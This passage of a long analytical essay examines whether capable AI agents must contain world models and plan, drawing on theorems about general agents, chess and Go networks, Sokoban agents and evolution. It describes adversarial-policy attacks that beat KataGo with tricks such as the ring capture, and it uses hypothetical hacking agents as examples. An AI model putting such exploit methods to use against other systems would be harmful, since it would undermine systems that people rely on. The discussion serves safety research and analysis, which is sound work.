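The device that kept a room at 20 °C in all weather needed only three rules because it had a single goal. Richens and colleagues study agents that handle many goals. They prove that if such an agent is competent at enough long goals, an outsider can use the agent's choices alone to work out approximately what every action does in every state.

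### Goals, depth and failure rate

The agents in the theorem are goal-conditioned policies, which take a goal and the history so far and return an action. The tea-carrying robot would be one if its owner could ask it to bring the tea, return the cup or wait by the door. The theorem assumes nothing about how the agent works inside or how it learned.

The theorem assumes more about the environment. There are finitely many states, the agent always knows which one it is in, and the transition function never changes. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other through some series of actions.

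A simple goal requires the agent to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step or eventually. Larger goals combine simple ones in two ways. In a sequence, the agent has to achieve the sub-goals in order, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, *n*. An either-or goal offers two or more sequences, and the agent succeeds by completing any of them. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair is likely to go wrong, the robot should find the engineer, so its choice provides information about the repair's chance of success.

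The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its failure rate, δ, compares it with the best possible agent:

P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves it)

If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve some goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 45% of the time. The condition must hold for every goal up to depth *n*, so an agent that always fails at even one achievable goal has a δ of 1.

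### How accurate the recovered model is

Let *P* be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state, and let *P̂* be the outsider's estimate. Theorem 1 is that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

The table gives the largest possible error when δ is 0.1, for an outcome that happens half the time and for one that happens one time in a hundred:

| Depth of goals, *n* | *P* = 0.5 | *P* = 0.01 |
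|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 51 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.007 |

When the true probability is 0.5, the bound at depth 2 doesn't restrict the estimate, because any estimate between 0 and 1 is already within 0.5 of the true value. At depth 501, the estimate must lie between about 0.47 and 0.53.

An agent can fail most of the time and still have to contain fairly accurate information about its environment, as long as its modest competence extends to very long goals. For example, an agent with a δ of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent, but at depth 501 the error in estimating a transition probability of 0.5 is still at most 0.1.

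The theorem guarantees less about rare outcomes. At depth 51, the error for the one-in-a-hundred outcome can be twice the probability itself, so the agent's choices might be the same as if the outcome never happened. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent, or one limited to shorter goals, may not have to learn about some unlikely transitions. For the tea robot, the rare outcome is a spill on the long route, but for an agent with access to a company's computers, it might be a disk wiped by a command that usually works.

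### Reading a probability off the agent's choices

The proof works by offering the agent a bet and watching which side it takes. Suppose an outsider wants to know how often the robot spills the tea on the rug, which is really one time in ten. The robot gets an either-or goal:

- beep now, then cross the rug 20 times with a full cup and spill at most *k* times, or
- flash a light now, then cross the rug 20 times with a full cup and spill more than *k* times.

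The first action commits the robot to one side. The outsider needs only that action, and repeats the question with different values of *k*:

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* spills | Chance of more than *k* spills | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 88% | Flash |
| 1 | 39% | 61% | Flash |
| 2 | 68% | 32% | Beep |
| 3 | 87% | 13% | Beep |

A perfect agent switches from flashing to beeping at *k* = 2, and the outsider's estimate is (2 − ½)/20, or 0.075. With 200 crossings, the agent would switch at 20, and the estimate would be 0.0975. Each crossing adds two sub-goals, reaching the rug and getting the right result, so 200 crossings make a goal of depth 401.

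An imperfect agent can switch at the wrong point, but only where the two sides are close. With a δ of 0.1, the robot still has to flash at *k* = 1, because 39% is less than nine tenths of 61%. With a δ of 0.4, it may beep there, and if it does, the estimate drops to 0.025.

The outsider repeats this for every state, action and outcome to recover the whole transition function. Unlike a probe, the procedure needs no access to the network's internals, so it would also work on a model whose developer keeps the weights private. It recovers what the agent's choices imply about the world, so if an agent acts consistently on mistaken beliefs, the procedure returns those beliefs, as Richens and colleagues point out.

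Goals that count spills are complicated, because 2 spills in 20 crossings can happen in 190 different orders and each order is a separate sequence. A simpler bet sets a run of one outcome against a run of the other. The robot can choose between spilling on a single crossing, which has a chance of 0.1, and making *m* crossings without a spill. It should prefer the spill-free run when *m* is 21, which has a chance of 0.109, but not when *m* is 22, which has a chance of 0.098. These two choices place the probability of a spill between 9.9% and 10.3%. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that bets between two such runs are enough in general, for agents that don't randomize and have a δ below one half. The number of bets needed for each probability grows only in proportion to *n*, so the agent doesn't have to be competent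 at every conceivable goal.

### A test on agents that break the rules

An agent violates the theorem's condition if it completely fails even one goal, so real agents rarely meet it. Richens and colleagues therefore tested a run-based procedure on agents that fell well short of the condition. They generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps in it, with ten agents for each amount of experience. All the agents completely failed some goals, so Theorem 1 did not apply to them.

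The procedure still recovered fairly accurate models from the more experienced agents. With 10,000 steps of experience, the average error was 0.066 when the goals had a maximum depth of 10, and 0.034 when the maximum depth was 50. Increasing the depth to 600 reduced the error only to 0.031, probably because most of the remaining error came from the agents' own mistakes about the environment. For agents with 500 steps of experience, the error never fell below 0.155.

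These agents were model-based, meaning that each had learned a transition function and planned with it, although the procedure used only the resulting choices. The experiment is good evidence that the procedure can recover a model that the researchers know is there, but it doesn't show that a model-free agent would develop one.

### Agents that care only about the next step

Theorem 2 concerns an agent that is perfect at every goal about the immediate next state but may be useless at longer-term goals. Nobody can recover any transition probability from its policy, even roughly.

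To see why, suppose the robot can walk quickly or slowly and spills equally often either way. A robot that always walks slowly then does as well as possible at the goal of not spilling on the next step, and also at the goal of spilling. This is true whether 1% or 99% of steps end in a spill, and the robot behaves the same way in both cases. Next-step choices can at most reveal which action makes an outcome more likely, not how likely the outcome is. Longer goals reveal more because an outsider can use them to make the robot choose between many repetitions of one outcome and many of another.

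The theorem shows that a myopic agent, one that optimizes only for immediate outcomes, doesn't need a world model. It may still have one, as Gemini 1.5 Flash may have had after MONA training.

### Randomness, hidden states and average performance

The 2025 proof covers only agents that never randomize and always see the true state. Several papers from 2026 criticize these restrictions and prove versions of the theorem without them.

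Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that randomize their choices, provided δ is below one half. An agent with a δ of one half could toss a coin between beeping and flashing every time, and its choices would reveal nothing. With a smaller δ, it has to favor the better option whenever the difference is large. The resulting error bound is looser than for an agent that doesn't randomize. For an even chance and a δ of 0.1, the bound is 0.19 instead of 0.11 at depth 51, and 0.05 instead of 0.03 at depth 501.

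He then proves that the same bound holds when the agent can't fully see its surroundings, even if every state looks the same to it. This is possible because the goals have no deadline. After its first action, a robot that can't tell the kitchen from the sofa can wander at random and will eventually cross the rug as often as the goal requires. Its only real decision is which side of the bet to take, and that depends only on the probability in question.

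Cifuentes acknowledges how artificial this is, because the goals refer to true states that the agent can't see, so it may achieve a goal without ever finding out. If the goals referred to its observations instead, and all states looked alike, a perfect agent would not need to know anything about the transition probabilities. The result might also not hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long. We can therefore infer little from the extension about an agent that has to find its way through a partly hidden computer network before someone notices it.

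In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) requires an agent to do well only on average over the betting goals, rather than on every goal. The recovered transition function is then accurate on average, even if the agent fails a few goals. This helps explain why the procedure worked on agents that failed some goals completely. For partly hidden environments, he proves a result about memory that resembles Wentworth's. Suppose the floor looks the same whether or not someone mopped it an hour ago, but the robot should bet confidently on a spill in one case and against it in the other. A robot whose memory is the same in both cases must regularly lose one of these bets.

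Nayebi also states a limit that applies to all these theorems: they can't force an agent to make distinctions that its goals never test.

### Agents that adapt to a changed world

An earlier theorem, in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), covers an agent that has one fixed objective but whose surroundings change. If the agent keeps making good decisions after a large enough range of changes, without retraining, it must have learned a causal model of whatever affects its success. A causal model can be used to predict what would happen if something intervened to change one of the variables. Correlations alone aren't enough for this.

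One of their examples is a doctor who sorts patients by risk and moves to a ward where patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. A simplified version shows how the proof works. Suppose everyone on the ward started out ill, the treatment cures 80% of those who get it, and the doctor can't see who was treated. The doctor labels patients high-risk if they are more likely than not to be ill. If a fraction *q* of the patients received the treatment, the chance that a given patient is still ill is 1 − 0.8*q*. This falls to one half when *q* is 0.625, so a good doctor stops labelling patients high-risk once *q* passes that point. An outsider who knows *q* and sees the labels change at 0.625 can calculate the cure rate as 1/(2 × 0.625), or 0.8.

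The proof applies this idea to every variable that affects the outcome, including ones the agent never sees. It covers almost all environments of the relevant type. For slightly imperfect agents, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to how far they are from perfect.

However, Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision has no effect on the environment. For example, labeling a patient doesn't change who is ill. Foresight requires knowing what one's own actions lead to, but the doctor only has to know what the treatment does. Richens and Everitt expected the result to carry over to agents that do affect their environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since proved this in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, giving the example of an industrial robot that moves around a plant and transforms products.

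Adapting to new surroundings requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in familiar ones. If two things in the house always change together, the robot can plan well without knowing which causes the other, until someone changes one of them separately.

### Containing a model and consulting it

The 2025 theorem implies that any agent competent at many long goals contains a world model, in the sense that an outsider could extract one from its policy. It doesn't require the agent to have an explicit predictor or to think ahead. Richens and colleagues write that they prove the existence of a world model in the policy, "not its specific use". Someone who thinks language-model agents are harmless might use the theorem to defend the claim that danger requires a world model, since a seriously dangerous agent would have to be competent at many long goals. But the theorem supports that claim only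 in this limited sense. The version in the conference proceedings is titled *General agents need world models*, but "contain", the verb in the other version's title, is closer to what they prove.

The tea robot could satisfy the theorem without using its model to carry tea. Suppose it decides how to bet by consulting a list of how often each action leads to each outcome, but chooses its route to the sofa using the two running scores. The outsider would recover an accurate transition function. If the owner removed the rug and corrected the list, the robot would bet differently but still take the long way around.

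Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so no agent could store a separate habit for each. An agent that handled a large share of them would have to compute its actions from something more compact, and a transition function is an obvious candidate. Real agents therefore seem unlikely to work from stored habits, but this argument depends on storage limits, which the theorem doesn't mention, and on the agent being far more general than the extraction procedure requires.

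### Narrow agents

The theorem is weakest as a reason for reassurance about agents with no recoverable world model. It implies only that such an agent falls short on some goal, which might be a harmless one, such as crossing a rug 20 times and spilling at most twice.

Even a single goal requires some information about the world. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers*, calculate how much. They assume an observer who, before seeing the policy, considers all possible transition functions equally likely. If the policy is perfect for one reward function that isn't constant, it gives the observer exactly *n* log *m* bits about the environment, where *n* is now the number of states and *m* the number of actions. This is just enough to pick one policy out of the *mⁿ* possible ones.

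With 20 states and 5 actions, that comes to about 46 bits. A full transition function for an environment of this size has 1,900 independent probabilities, so 46 bits are far too few to specify it. A perfect specialist has to contain some information about its environment, but far less than the world model in Theorem 1 contains.

Many worrying agents would fall between a specialist and a fully general agent. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the theorem for agents that plan well with a limited set of actions that reliably do what the agent intends. Such an agent must contain a partial world model that covers those actions, but the model may leave out everything else. For example, an agent that broke into company networks and could complete many different multi-step tasks there would, if it met the theorem's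 conditions, have to contain a model of what its commands do, but it might know nothing about the world outside those networks.

One experiment suggests that a partial model can be more useful than a full one. An LLM predicted the results of moving blocks on a simulated table, and a separate search program used these predictions to choose moves. With three blocks and a budget of four simulated searches, the program found no rewarding state when it considered every possible move. When it considered only moves that the LLM had judged feasible, it completed the task in five steps on average. These results are averages over only four runs. They also don't show what an LLM does when it acts by itself, because a separate program did the search.

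### Outcomes that nobody can reverse

The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other excludes permanent damage. After a spill, the robot has to be able to return to the rug with a full cup. If a spill destroyed the robot, it couldn't spill twice in 20 crossings, and its bets would no longer reveal how likely a spill was. As long as a spill was less likely than not, the robot would choose the side with few spills for every value of *k*, whether the chance of destroying itself was 1% or 40%.

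Richens and colleagues speculate that the risk of death could have led animals to develop world models, because a fatal mistake leaves no chance to try again. Their theorem doesn't formally cover this case, because it assumes that every state can be reached from every other, and no other state can be reached from death. This assumption also excludes other irreversible outcomes, such as deleting a file that has no backup or letting strangers read a secret.

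Most of the later work keeps the assumption. Cifuentes states it, as do Khetarpal and colleagues, and Nayebi states it for environments that the agent fully observes. Nayebi's theorems about partly hidden environments don't include it, because they use a different kind of bet. The agent chooses between betting that a given series of actions will have a particular result and taking a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. If the robot prefers a 5% ticket to betting that it will destroy itself on the rug, but prefers that bet to a 1% ticket, it puts the risk between 1% and 5%, and it never has to cross the rug more than once.

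With ten tickets spread evenly from 5% to 95%, an observer can recover a perfect bettor's probabilities with a typical error of at most 0.05. If the bettor falls short of the best possible result by an average of 1%, this limit rises to 0.15, which is too imprecise to distinguish a remote risk of disaster from a substantial one.

This version covers irreversible outcomes, but it assumes more about the agent. The agent announces its bet, and the environment then carries out a series of actions fixed in advance as part of the question. To do well, the agent must therefore predict the results of actions it didn't choose. Nayebi argues that this loses no generality, since any agent could commit internally to one of two plans before acting. But the theorem still applies only to agents that do well on these bets, and an agent can be good at breaking into computers without ever having bet on what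 it might destroy there.

These gaps also limit how much the theorems could help with safety. Richens and colleagues hope that researchers will extract world models from capable agents and use them to check the agents' plans before the agents act. These checks would be most valuable for plans that could cause rare or permanent damage, but Theorem 1 gives only a loose guarantee about rare outcomes and none about environments where damage is permanent.

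## Strong game play without search

The theorems about general agents do not settle whether a competent agent ever uses the world model it contains. Games are good for studying this because researchers can switch off a program's search, measure how well it still plays, and look inside its network for signs of look-ahead.

Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, generates long sequences of possible moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. If competent goal pursuit required this kind of search, a program that never generated future positions would play chess badly.

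### A chess network that learned from Stockfish

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained such a program for *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. The 15.3 billion estimates took up to 50 milliseconds each, and would have taken a single machine about 24 years. They trained a transformer, the type of network that LLMs use, to predict these estimates.

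The program uses the network to score every legal move, then plays the one with the highest score. The scores are like the tea robot's *Q* values, except that the network learned them from Stockfish's searches instead of from an agent's own experience. The network also has to score moves in positions that weren't in its training data, because almost every chess game soon reaches a new one. Only 1.33% of the starting positions in a set of 10,000 test puzzles had appeared in the training data, yet the largest network, with 270 million parameters, solved 95.4% of the puzzles, each of which required a sequence of correct moves.

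In fast games against people on Lichess, this network reached a rating of 2895, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid that label. They point out that online ratings run well above in-person ones, and that no network of this kind has played at the slow time controls of serious tournaments. Against other programs on Lichess, the network's rating was only 2299. To explain the gap, Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people resign lost games that a program would keep playing, that ratings may not be comparable between the two groups, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

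The network was weaker than the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data. In a tournament among programs, the network was rated 2299 and Stockfish 2711, so the network should score about 9% of the points in games between them.

The network's clearest failure came in positions it had already won. Several moves might all score near 100%, including one that mates in three moves and another in five. The network didn't carry a plan from one move to the next, so it could alternate between winning plans until the game became a draw or even a loss. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by letting Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them scored above 99%. The program's published strength therefore includes a little search, in the positions where the lack of a plan was most likely to waste its advantage.

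### Leela with and without search

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, also learns from search results, but they come from earlier versions of itself. During self-play, the program searches before each move and spends more of the search on moves that look promising. Its policy network then learns to predict how much of the search each move received. As a result, each new network can find without search some of what the previous one could find only by searching.

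Ruoss and colleagues tested both programs in three ways in their tournament:

| Program | Plays the network's top move | Plays the move to the best next position | Searches (400 simulations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

The second method uses an explicit world model, although researchers often describe both it and the first as playing "without search". The program applies the rules of chess to generate the position after each legal move, and the network evaluates each position. Only the first method picks a move without generating any resulting positions. Using the first method, Leela played about as well as the network that had learned from Stockfish. Full search raised Leela's rating by 566 points, enough to score about 96% against the version that played its top move without searching.

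Leela's networks have since improved. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer network is rated 2374 when it plays its top move and 2466 when it evaluates each next position, on a scale that fixes Ruoss and colleagues' largest network at 2299. When it plays its top move, the newer network uses about a fiftieth as much computation per move as Ruoss and colleagues' network. It learned from games that an older network played against itself, searching 600 positions before each move.

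A network's immediate judgment can occasionally be better than a long search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a position in which one side was far behind but could build a fortress, a defensive setup that the opponent cannot break. The paper's network gave the only drawing move a probability of 92.8% and rated a draw as by far the most likely result. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still rated the position as almost certainly won for the other side. Monroe and Chalmers chose this example to illustrate the network's style, so it doesn't show how often the network judges a position better than search does.

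Forced checkmates show the limits of playing without search. Miłosz and colleagues tested the newer Leela network on puzzles that it could solve only by choosing a move that kept the mate available at every turn:

| Moves to checkmate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |

A longer mate requires more correct moves in a row, but this explains only part of the decline. If a five-move puzzle becomes a typical four-move puzzle after the right first move, the network must find that first move in about 75% of five-move puzzles to solve 58% of them. When the mate is one move away, it finds the right move in 99.9% of puzzles.

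Miłosz and colleagues then trained this network further by having it play against itself without any search. About 2,000 training steps raised its score on a larger set of puzzles from 93.9% to 94.9%, but its rating rose by only about 12 points (±8). The run was short and longer training might achieve more, but most of the network's strength came from imitating a search. They also trained a version only on puzzles. It solved 96.8% of them, but its rating was 258 points lower than before, so calculating short tactical sequences is only part of playing well.

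### Go, StarCraft and Dota

In some earlier systems, the foresight came from people. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used search, but its policy network could also play alone. This network first learned to predict the moves of expert human players, then learned to win games against versions of itself. Without search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong Go program that did search. AlphaStar, which DeepMind introduced in 2019 for the strategy game StarCraft II, also started by imitating people and then improved through rewards. It ranked above 99.8% of active human players without searching. The players whom these networks imitated had presumably thought ahead, so the networks could learn good moves without learning how the players found them.

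OpenAI Five is a better test of what rewards alone can do. It played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players fight for control of a map. OpenAI's *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that it trained through self-play, without human games or search. In 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions. Its designers supplied some foresight by adding rewards for intermediate achievements that usually help a team win. Dota 2 also gives constant feedback, which lets a player correct many errors within seconds, so a policy may need less foresight there than in chess.

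### Signs of look-ahead inside Leela

A program can play without search while its network looks ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for such internal look-ahead in an earlier Leela policy network (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024). The network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can see where on the board it stores information.

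Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't, because they wanted positions in which rules of thumb would probably fail. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. They count each side's move separately, so the rook move is the third. If Leela looks ahead, its activations should contain information about h4 while it is still choosing the knight move.

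They first tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they altered the board, for example by removing a piece, in a way that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original board but replaced the activations for one square, in one layer, with those from the altered board. If this made Leela less likely to choose the right move, the square must have held information Leela needed.

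The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 of 15 reduced the odds of the correct first move by enough, on average, to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Jenner and colleagues compared this with the effect of patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the square they had altered. That effect would lower 50% only to about 37%.

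They also traced how the information travels. Transformers contain attention heads, which copy information between positions, and in Leela each position is a square. One head often copied information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Cutting this single connection lowered a probability of 50% to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles, a larger effect than cutting all 4,095 other connections in that head. Other heads connect squares that a particular piece could move between. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, the team identified the heads for the piece that would land on the third move's destination, and blocked the information they carried from that square. In the knight puzzle, this would be like preventing the network from registering what a rook on h4 attacks. The drop was at least as large as the one from 50% to 18% in 60% of these puzzles.

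Finally, they trained a probe to read the third move from the activations. It identified the move's destination with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random weights, so the 92% came mostly from what the trained network had learned.

These results meet both requirements for internal prediction, since Leela's activations contain information about a future move and changing them affects the present one. But the team chose puzzles that Leela solved and that probably required look-ahead, so the results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary games. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the other puzzles. The experiments also followed only one line of play and didn't test whether Leela compares several.

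Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the study of look-ahead to the fifth and seventh moves, counting both sides' moves, so the seventh is the player's own fourth. A probe identified a move's destination less accurately the further ahead the move was. Accuracy for the seventh move was low but better than on a random network, and Cruz suggests that this is near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. This is consistent with the results on forced mates, where a newer Leela network missed more solutions as they became longer.

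Cruz also examined 609 positions in which Leela had no clear preference between two good continuations. Disrupting the activations for the *third* move of one continuation often made Leela more likely to choose the *first* move of the other. This suggests that Leela was considering later consequences of both, which is closer to a small search than the single line that Jenner and colleagues studied. However, Cruz says that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The same head helped with the third, fifth and seventh moves, but its role depended on which squares the moves shared and whether the line ended in checkmate.

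This evidence comes from networks that learned to imitate a search. Looking ahead would have helped them predict the search's results, so it isn't surprising that they learned to look ahead to some extent.

### When Leela finds a move and plays another

Look-ahead doesn't guarantee that a network will play the right move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues. They applied its final output stage after each layer to see which move it would have chosen at that point. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer, but the network played a different move.

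The network still looked ahead in these puzzles. A probe could identify the third move's destination with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. Cutting the connection between the third and first moves' destinations again made the correct move less likely. But 87% of the correct solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of the puzzles the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. Its later layers increasingly favored moves that protected its king and reduced the opponent's threats.

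To test whether this caution caused the failures, Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the change produced 519 new solutions but lost 129 earlier ones.

Leela certainly had information it didn't use, and the rats that kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted may have too. So if an AI agent makes an obviously shortsighted mistake, that is only weak evidence that nothing in the agent predicted the result.

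*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines BT4, the newer Leela network that Miłosz and colleagues used. The paper breaks BT4's activations down into features that a chess player can often interpret, such as "the opponent's rook defends this square", and traces which features contributed to each candidate move.

In one position, White could mate in one move by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 gave this move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. When Lin and colleagues copied the feature for a rook's defense onto h7, as if a black rook protected the pawn there, the probability of the queen move fell to 9.3%, so the network was using information about whether Black could recapture. When they suppressed the feature for White's own pawn on g2, which had no part in the mate, the probability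 rose to 90.6%. They conclude that BT4 had given too much weight to defense, much like the network in the sacrifice puzzles. BT4 finds 99.9% of mates in one, so such misses are rare.

Across many positions, the two leading moves shared on average only about 7% of their most important features. This suggests that BT4 evaluates its candidate moves largely in parallel. That doesn't require look-ahead, since a network could use separate rules of thumb for each move. One of the team's other case studies does show look-ahead like that found by Jenner and colleagues, but the team didn't measure how common it is.

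### Planning learned from reward

Sokoban is a better test of whether look-ahead can develop without a teacher that uses search. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to finish.

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), by Guez and colleagues at DeepMind, trained an agent to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. The agent had no built-in world model and no search procedure. It used only standard network components, including a memory that carried information between steps. It did better than agents with built-in planning structures, and it could handle levels it hadn't seen before. It also performed better when given extra time to compute before acting, which suggests that it was planning, since a fixed set of habits wouldn't benefit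 from extra time.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, looked inside a network of this kind and found a representation of a plan. They could use it to predict the network's actions about 50 steps ahead, and they showed that it causally affected those actions. The plan became longer and better during the first few steps of a level. The agent sometimes walked in circles at the start, which gave the network more time to compute before the agent made a push it couldn't undo. Training rewarded this behavior, although nobody had programmed it.

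According to Sandmann and colleagues, Bush and colleagues (2025) also identified planning in a Sokoban network and showed that it affected the network's output. In Bush and colleagues' title, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, "model-free" describes only how the agent learns, so it does not contradict "planning."

A follow-up to Taufeeque and colleagues' work, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), describes how the plans form. The network stores the direction in which it will push a box from each square, and it extends these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the goals. The weights that extend the paths encode how each action changes a position, so they are part of a learned transition model. But on a level of 40 by 40 squares, the plan faded before it extended beyond 10 to 15 squares, and the network failed.

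This is the strongest evidence from games that a world model can arise without anyone building one. It weakens any argument that an agent must lack foresight because its developers trained it with a model-free method. It also gives some support to premise 1, that dangerous goal pursuit needs foresight, because training on reward alone produced a network that planned before acting in a game where mistakes are often permanent.

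### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

A program can play well on average and still have serious weaknesses, even if it uses search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's policy network alone plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and with enough search the program is far better than any human.

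The team trained adversaries by having them play many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Training them took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

One adversary beat KataGo's network, playing without search, in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early, while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. After the researchers blocked this trick, another adversary learned to let KataGo surround one of the adversary's groups with a ring of stones, and then to capture the entire ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. This adversary otherwise played so badly that it lost even to amateurs. But human experts learned the ring attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without help from a computer.

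More search made KataGo less vulnerable to the ring attack, but the attack still won 72% of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, down from 97% at 4,096. KataGo has a perfect world model, since it has the rules of Go and can compute the exact board after any series of moves. But its search relies on a network to select which moves to explore and evaluate the resulting positions, and the network misjudges rings. A world model therefore protects an agent only if the agent examines the right possibilities and recognizes bad outcomes. The same would apply to the safety check that LeCun proposes.

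Defending KataGo has proved difficult. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developer had already added positions from the ring attack to its training, and the resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. The team then trained new adversaries. One used a larger ring and won 56% of its games against KataGo's May 2024 network, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another exploited an unrelated weakness, inducing KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of its games against a December 2023 network that searched 512 positions per move.

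For the second defense, the team alternated between training attackers and defenders for nine rounds. The final defender could usually beat all the earlier attackers if it searched a little. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computation used for the defender, won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move. For the third defense, the team replaced KataGo's network with a transformer, in case the original design was to blame, but ring attacks beat that too. They suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never have to learn about certain positions.

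These defenses made attacks harder, particularly when KataGo searched more. But a human can easily learn to recognize a ring, while KataGo had to learn each variation almost separately. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists KataGo's exploitability among the known flaws of superhuman Go programs. It also mentions that ELF OpenGo, another such program, often mishandled ladders, a pattern that beginners learn.

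These gaps offer little reassurance. KataGo easily beats almost every opponent who doesn't know its weakness, and finding that weakness required a deliberate attack with access to the network. An AI agent with similar gaps could be highly effective in the situations it trained on but fail badly in one that a person would find easy.

### How far games support premise 1

These results rule out the strongest reading of premise 1, that an agent can pursue a difficult goal only if it generates and compares possible futures before acting. Leela's policy network plays expert chess without doing this, in positions that neither it nor anyone else has seen. A weaker reading, which requires only some internal look-ahead, is harder to test with games because the networks that researchers have examined most closely do look ahead in some positions. Jenner and colleagues measured how disrupting this look-ahead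 affects performance on puzzles, not whole games, so it is unclear how well Leela would play without it. OpenAI Five may be a better counterexample, but we can't tell from its success alone whether its network had learned to plan.

Much of the foresight behind these systems' play comes from searches used in their training. One chess network learned what usually works from Stockfish's searches, and another learned it from Leela's own searches. An agent that imitates competent planners can therefore benefit from foresight it doesn't have itself. The same may be true of language models, which learn from text by people who planned the actions they describe.

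Games are also unusually easy to practice. Monroe and Chalmers trained their largest network on 500 million games of about 200 positions each, and losing any of them did no damage. The rules never changed, and the result was always clear. Some harmful tasks are fairly similar. For example, an agent could practice breaking into disposable copies of common computer systems and get a clear result each time. Games are much weaker evidence about plans that an agent cannot rehearse, since even the best networks without search became less reliable as the checkmate got further away.

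## Harm from pathogens, invasive species and evolution

Natural selection is the standard example of a blind optimizer, a process that produces effective solutions without representing any future outcome. It runs far more trials than any game-playing network does in training. Some of its solutions kill large numbers of people, which is a problem for the claim that great harm requires foresight.

### Bacteria on a giant plate

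Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016), in *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, filmed *E. coli* evolving resistance to the antibiotic trimethoprim. They filled a dish 120 centimeters long and 60 wide with nutrient jelly and divided it into bands. The outermost bands contained no drug, and the next ones contained three times the dose that normally stops the bacteria from growing. The dose then rose tenfold with each band, reaching 3,000 times the dose that normally stops growth in the middle band.

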